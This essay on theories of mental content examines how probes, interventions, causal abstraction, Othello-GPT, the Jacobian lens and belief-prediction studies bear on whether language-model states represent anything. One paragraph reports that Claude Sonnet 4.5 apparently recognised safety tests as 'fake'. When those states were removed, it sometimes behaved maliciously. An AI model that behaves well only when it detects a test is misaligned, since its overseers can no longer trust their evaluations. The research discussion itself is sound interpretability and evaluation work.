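Four hypothetical networks respond in the same way to every input. Developers trained the first on text and human ratings. The second runs from a copy of the first network's file. The third has weights from a random number generator that happen to match those of the first. An engineer chose each of the fourth network's weights by hand and gave it the same internal organisation as the first.

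In the table, a name beside a verdict means that author has given or argued for it. "Inferred" means the verdict appears to follow from the theory.

| Theory | Trained | Copied | Random | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-armed inferential role | Some content (Piantadosi and Hill) | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) |
| Long-armed role | Content that reaches things through people and text (inferred) | Same (inferred) | Same if only present links count; otherwise less at first (inferred) | As for random (inferred) |
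| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Depends on present laws (inferred) | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) |
| Success semantics | None without desires (inferred) | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) |
| Teleosemantics, if training counts as selection | Content (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Same (inferred) | None (inferred) | Only what its maker's purposes provide (inferred) |
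| Shea's theory | Possibly about the world (Williams) | Same (inferred) | None at first (inferred) | What its designer intended (inferred) |
| Theories that require natural selection | None (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Meaning from speakers' intentions | Outputs meaningless (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) |

The copied network should be the least controversial case. When people use a chatbot, they use a copy of a file that training produced, so a history-based theorist who denied content to copies would deny it to practically every model in use. She doesn't have to, because biological functions also pass from one generation to the next by copying. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly accept that a photocopy of a meaningful book is meaningful because the machine preserves what the author wrote.

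A random match to a large network is as unlikely as Swampman. With 100 billion weights of 16 binary digits each, the chance of matching them all is one in 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion, a number with about 480 billion digits. But chance matches are common in very small networks. The smallest consists of a single artificial neuron, which might have two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If a computer chooses each weight at random from −1, 0 and 1, and the threshold from −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the chance of getting this combination is one in 27.

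Papineau said in 2001 that creatures like Swampman would threaten teleosemantics if they actually existed, and these neurons do exist. He could reasonably answer that something so simple represents nothing, wherever it came from. The harder case is a medium-sized network that someone finds by generating millions at random and keeping the one that performs best. Each network's weights are random, but this process is more literally selection than gradient descent is, because it keeps only the best of a population of variants. On Shea's theory, being kept for what it does could give even a single random network functions, and its states would then acquire contents without any change in how the network works.

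The history-based theorists and Cummins disagree about the hand-built network. Cummins thinks a designer's intentions make no difference to what a machine's states represent. Millikan and Shea can both say that the network gets functions from its designer, though these functions depend on her thoughts. How she chose the weights also matters. If she typed them in from a printout of the trained network, her network is a copy, and its states would have the functions that training produced.

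Hattiangadi and Schoubye's closest example to these four networks is a community that writes English\*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. They suggest that a model trained on English\* would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, and they use this to argue that models aren't sensitive to whether a text makes sense. The example is also a Twin Earth case for networks. If the meanings differ only by a swap like Putnam's, true sentences of English will also be true in English\*, and human raters in both communities will reward the same answers. The two models would then have the same short-armed roles, although they were rewarded in training for getting different things right. On a history-based theory that counts such rewards, their states can have different contents, and examining the weights would not reveal the difference.

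## Testing whether a network's states are used as representations

Researchers can record every activation in a network and change any of them, even if the network's weights don't reveal what training rewarded. They can therefore test whether the network uses the information that an observer finds in it, which matters for nearly every theory of content.

A network can carry information that it never uses. Suppose a model has to judge whether film reviews are favourable. An early layer may register that a review contains the word "Tuesday", and traces of this may survive in later layers even though the verdict doesn't depend on them. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, could then identify the reviews that mention Tuesday with great accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites such leftovers as a reason not to infer from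 a probe's success that the model depends on what the probe finds.

### Readable, usable and used

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which scientists talk about representation. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or have a format that the system could easily read. At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does.

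A rat in a maze may have brain states that carry detailed information about the texture of the walls. This information doesn't help the rat follow the corridors to the cheese, but it becomes useful if the rat decides to climb out. Information also has to be in a usable format. Signals leaving the eye carry enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before it can act on that information. Processing can't add information about the object, but it can make the information easier to use. Researchers often test for a usable format with a linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They assume that if such a simple device can read a property, later parts of the system can too.

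Level 3 requires a different kind of experiment. When a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, many of its brain cells carry information about the direction of individual dots, but only some of them influence its judgement about which way the whole cloud is drifting. Neuroscientists think a region called MT represents the cloud's direction, partly because interfering with MT changes the monkey's decisions.

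The theories of content in this debate differ in which level they need, and in what they need besides.

| Theory | Level required | What an experiment on the present system leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | 1 | Nothing |
| Fodor | 1, and 3 for a state that takes part in thinking | Which causal links depend on which |
| Neander | 1, for past responses | What selection favoured |
| Millikan and Papineau | 3, in the past | How earlier uses succeeded |
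| Shea | 3 | What stabilised the system's task |
| Role theories | 3, including uses the system would make in other circumstances | For short-armed roles, what the states refer to |
| Success semantics | 3, in action | What the agent wants |

All of these theories require more than Level 2. Whether a state counts as usable depends on the researcher's choice of decoder and task, and Baker and colleagues accept that nothing at Level 2 settles disagreements about either. On most of the theories, a successful probe is therefore a reason to investigate further.

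### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) sets out how to test whether a language model's activations represent a property, such as being a noun. In her invented example, BERT, a model from 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Harding proposes that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if they could in principle misrepresent it. She offers these conditions for both teleosemanticists and role theorists to adapt.

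A probe tests for information. Let H(Z) be our uncertainty about a property Z before we look at the activations *h*, and let H(Z|*h*) be the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that the activations carry is the difference:

I(Z; *h*) = H(Z) − H(Z|*h*).

A probe's expected error, measured in the same units, can't be lower than H(Z|*h*), so subtracting that error from H(Z) gives a minimum for the information the activations carry about Z. If half the nouns in a text are singular and half are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

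However, a powerful probe may succeed by computing the property itself, because activations preserve nearly all the information in the input. Researchers therefore check whether the same kind of probe can also learn labels assigned to words at random. If it can, it may be memorising the answers.

To test whether a network uses the information in its states, researchers reduce that information and see whether the network does worse. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it relies on a record of which nouns are singular, removing that record should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the change may also damage the model's record of the sentence's syntactic structure, which could make its answer worse for a different reason. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give nearly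 the same readings before and after the change.

Removing exactly one piece of information is hard. One common method is to train a linear probe to detect a property, delete whatever the probe relied on, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. A more complex probe can still recover the property, so later layers may recover it too. The method may also delete other information. If two properties go together so closely that nobody can change the network's information about one without changing its information about the other, Harding thinks it may be indeterminate which of them the network represents. The frog's signal, which could mean *food* or *small dark thing*, may be an example.

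To test for misrepresentation, researchers change the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leave everything else as it was, and check whether BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word. The same technique can shift an activation toward any other reading, so researchers could also shift a noun's activation toward a verb reading and check whether BERT makes the corresponding error.

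As Harding states it, the correction test is slightly too easy to pass. Suppose the probes gave *noun* and *verb* equal probability before the intervention. Pushing the activation toward *noun* might still improve BERT's judgement, and the test would then count the original activation as a misrepresentation, although it favoured neither answer. It would be better to require that the probes favour the wrong answer before the intervention.

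The test also needs a standard for what counts as a better output, which Harding takes from the task the researcher is studying. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account of representation should not be relative to a task. The choice of task can change the result. If a pre-trained model's only task is to predict text, and most writers get some fact wrong, correcting the model's state about that fact would make its predictions worse. The test would then find no misrepresentation, but it would find one if the task were to answer truthfully.

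*Representation in large language models* also leaves misrepresentation off its list of conditions, on the grounds that neither representing nor misrepresenting explains anything by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call the condition redundant for their purposes. They require a belief to be accurate, and if the model's behaviour gets worse as the belief becomes less accurate, they take that as evidence that the model uses the belief. Only a state that can be inaccurate could provide such evidence, so they seem to lose little by dropping the condition.

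### Swapping states between runs

Harding's tests show whether a state matters to a task, but not how it works together with other states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) specifies exactly what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm.

Their example is an algorithm that takes four digits, each 0 or 1. It sets B₁ to 1 if the first two digits match and to 0 if they don't, and sets B₂ in the same way for the last two. Its answer, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. They also describe a small network whose first hidden layer has four units:

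*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁),

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

If the first two digits match, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. If they don't, one is 1 and the other is 0. We can therefore find B₁ by checking whether *h*₁ equals *h*₂, and B₂ by checking whether *h*₃ equals *h*₄. Later layers combine the four units so that the output is 0 when the algorithm's answer is 1, and positive when its answer is 0.

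This shows only that B₁ and B₂ are readable. To test whether the network uses them as the algorithm does, we run it on two inputs and copy *h*₁ and *h*₂ from one run into the other.

| Run | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Digits 1, 1, 1, 0, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ copied from the second run | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither input has the answer 1 by itself, but the algorithm implies that the mixture should, and the network's output does fall to 0. The general requirement is that

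τ(Run(L*ᵢ*)) = Run(H*ω*₍*ᵢ*₎),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. If we intervene on the network and then translate the result, we must get the same values as if we had made the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. When this holds for every intervention in the chosen set, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

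This is close to what a role theorist means by a role, and more exact than anything Block or Harman provided. It covers what the state would do in other circumstances as well as what it does now. But the role is short-armed, so it doesn't determine whether the digits stand for votes, coins or anything else.

The result also depends on which translations we allow. Consider a second circuit that computes B₁ and separately works out the final answer from the four digits. It stores that answer in a part called D, then copies it to the output. No part of this circuit records whether the last two digits match. But if we define B₂ as 1 when B₁ and D are equal and 0 otherwise, B₂ always has the right value. If we also count changing B₁ and D together as a single intervention on B₁, the second circuit carries out the original algorithm. If we may change only one part at a time, it doesn't, because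 changing B₁ alone has no effect on the output.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that lax translation rules may lead to too many claims about representation. This is a version of the problem with the adding machine, whose states an observer could read in more than one way. Interventions rule out many of the unwanted readings, but someone still has to decide which parts of a network are the natural ones to intervene on. That is much less obvious in a model with billions of weights than in a circuit with seven parts.

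### A board inside a network

The best-known experiment of this kind on a language model involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", which didn't include the rules or show the board. The model still tended to produce legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

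Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board, so the position could be read from the activations. To test whether the model used this information, they changed the activations so that the probes classified a disc as the opposite colour. Chalmers reports that when they changed the activations in this way for a black disc on e4, the model's moves suited a white disc there better than a black one.

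Suppose it is Black's turn and Black has a disc on e5. Black can trap the disc on e4 by playing e3 if that disc is white, but not if it is black. If a model relies on an internal record of the board, editing that record to change e4 from black to white should therefore make the model more likely to play e3, even though the list of moves it was given hasn't changed.

The experiment shows that the model uses its record, but not that *black* and *white* are the right descriptions of what it records. Li and colleagues had needed non-linear probes, but later in 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work very well if trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. The two descriptions carry the same information if one knows whose turn it is, but the success of the simpler probe suggests that the model organises its record by player rather than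 by colour. One could test this by copying the state for a white disc from one of Black's turns into one of White's. If the state stands for the opponent's disc, the model should now treat the square as holding a black disc.

Role theorists can cite Othello-GPT as a clear case of a state whose effects match those of a belief about the position. A teleosemanticist who counts training as selection can accept the same content, because training rewarded predicting moves and which moves are legal depends on the position. A theorist who ties content to causes has more difficulty, since the model never had contact with a board. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the list of moves determines the position, so it hardly matters whether the model represents the text or the game. The difference matters more for a fact like which city is the capital of Poland, since no list of sentences about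 Warsaw determines it.

### What a model is ready to say

Othello-GPT plays a single game. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) intervened on the kind of models people use as chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They borrow the term "workspace" from a theory of consciousness but take no position on whether models have experiences.

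A probe relates a state to some property of the input. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, instead relates a state to what it would lead the model to say. For each layer, they calculate how much a small change in an activation would alter the model's final activations, at that point in the text and at every later one. They then average the results over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer).

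Applying J to an activation gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Because J is an average, it picks out words that the state would tend to produce in many contexts, whether or not the model is about to produce them in this one. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word occurred in the prompt or the answer. In another case, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code.

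Experimenters can also use the lens to swap values within an activation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has a value of 6 for "Poland" and 1 for "France". The experimenters would exchange the two values and leave the rest of the activation alone. If the model then gave Paris as the country's capital, that would be good evidence that it had been using the state in its reasoning and not just preparing to say "Poland".

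Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed all the states the lens identifies. The model could still speak fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it performed poorly on more complex reasoning. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised it was being tested. When the experimenters removed the states corresponding to these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before.

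These results favour theories that look at how a system uses its states. The states that affect what the network says also affect its reasoning and conduct, much as a person's beliefs do. This is better evidence of a belief-like role than a probe could give, though the lens is approximate. It finds only single-token concepts unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

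The lens labels each state with a word, and readers supply the word's usual meaning, but the label doesn't establish what the state represents. A state that makes a model likely to output "bug" might represent a fault in the code, or only that a programmer would probably use that word there.

One of the experiments separates present role from past selection. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, which they had not trained directly. Removing the states that the training had produced largely reversed the improvement. A role theorist will count the effects on both statements and behaviour as part of what the states mean. A history-based theorist will say that training favoured the states because they produced certain statements, and that their effect on behaviour is a by-product,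 at least until further training rewards it. The two theorists might therefore assign different contents to the same states, and no further intervention on the model would show which was right.

### Do stated beliefs predict choices?

Unlike these experiments, Dennett's test for beliefs concerns only behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to language models helps predict what the models do.

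Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model had to assess whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it followed a game of Werewolf and had to work out whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They used sixteen prompts for each case, asking for a numerical probability in one, a rougher judgement of likelihood in two, and a decision, such as whether to test the patient, in the other thirteen.

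Twelve of the decisions came with explicit instructions about risk, in three equivalent forms. For example, a model might have to decide whether to accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not. If *p* is its degree of belief that the patient has the disease, it should accept when

4*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, which means that *p* > 1/5.

The model should make the same choice whether the prompt sets the threshold for acting at a probability of 20 per cent or specifies that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Because the prompts state the payoffs, this partly solves the problem of the bet on rain, where a person's choice could reflect either her belief or how much she wanted the money. It works only if the model adopts those payoffs.

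Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. The probability that the model says yes to a decision must rise with *z* according to a simple formula:

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), where β is positive.

They fitted α and β for each prompt on some of the cases. On new cases, they estimated *z* from the model's judgements of likelihood and used that estimate to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. If a model's answers to different prompts were unrelated, no value of *z* would predict much.

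The predictions were good for the most capable models, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95, and much worse for the weaker ones. The score is the standard measure of how often the prediction correctly ranks a pair of cases in which the model responded differently, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the predictions also remained accurate for a form of instruction, or an area, that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula.

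A model's stated probability was usually a good predictor by itself. For the best models, it had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. If those answers raised the score from 0.5 to 0.9, for instance, the stated probability alone would raise it above 0.86. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher degree of belief when the prompt described the choice as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent.

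The results with explicit payoffs are evidence that *z* measures more than how alarming a case looks. Alarm could raise both the stated probability and the tendency to act. But the strongest model came close to acting at the thresholds it was given, and alarm alone wouldn't make it act at 5 per cent under one instruction and at 33 per cent under another.

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether the belief belongs to a model's weights or to a particular copy of the model. They had two of the models reason about the same case several times and elicited probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The weights alone therefore don't determine what a model believes about a case. A copy that has reasoned its way to suspecting one player may believe something that another copy doesn't.

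The study strongly supports the claim that the notion of belief is useful for predicting what capable models do, at least in single decisions with two possible answers. On Dennett's view, that is most of what it takes to have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Block would be such a sceptic if the answers came from an enormous lookup table. The results also don't determine exactly what is believed. If *z* measured confidence that a doctor would diagnose kidney disease, rather than confidence that the patient has it, the model could give all the same answers. Telling these apart would require cases in which doctors are wrong and the model has evidence that they are.

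### When networks resemble one another

Role theorists who give up on sameness of content need a way to measure how similar two whole systems are. Machine learning researchers do this by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing which inputs produce similar activations in each. If each network has similar activations for "dog" and "wolf" but very different ones for "teapot", the networks are aligned to that extent, even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

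In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that networks become more aligned with one another as they grow larger and more capable, even when some process images and others process text. To explain this, they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that there is one underlying reality and that any sufficiently capable model will learn to approximate it.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment between networks can't support a conclusion about what they represent. Two networks might treat huskies as wolves in the same way, and a measure of alignment would count this as similarity without showing that either had made a mistake. Alignment also doesn't explain why a state that responds to both animals should represent one rather than the other, so the disjunction problem remains.

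Some of the alignment may be due to chance. Landau and Keren describe a reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. If each comparison had a 1 per cent chance of producing a misleading match, 10 independent comparisons would produce at least one about 10 per cent of the time, and 200 would do so about 87 per cent of the time. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for the size of the networks' activation spaces, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some more modest, local forms of alignment remained.

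This weakens the case that convergence shows networks represent the world as it is. It matters less to a role theorist who wants to compare two systems, because the remaining local alignment may be enough for some comparisons. But she can't treat a high score as evidence of similar concepts without checking what score chance would produce.

Researchers have also compared networks directly with the world. In a study Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave colour words to three language models and compared the resulting activations with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but better than chance. Williams points out that it could be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else, such as the way people use colour words. On Shea's theory, the match would determine what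 the activations represent only if the model exploited it. One could test this by moving the activation for "turquoise" closer to the one for "olive" and checking whether the model then describes the two colours as more alike.

Neural stitching, which Baker and colleagues place at Level 3, is a similar test for alignment between networks. Researchers feed the activations from one network into the later layers of another. If the second network performs nearly as well as before, its later layers can use the first network's states in place of its own. This is better evidence of a shared role than matching patterns of similarity, because it depends on what the states do. But it still compares only short-armed roles, so a network trained on English could exchange states with one trained on English\*, where the same sentences have other meanings, with no loss of performance.
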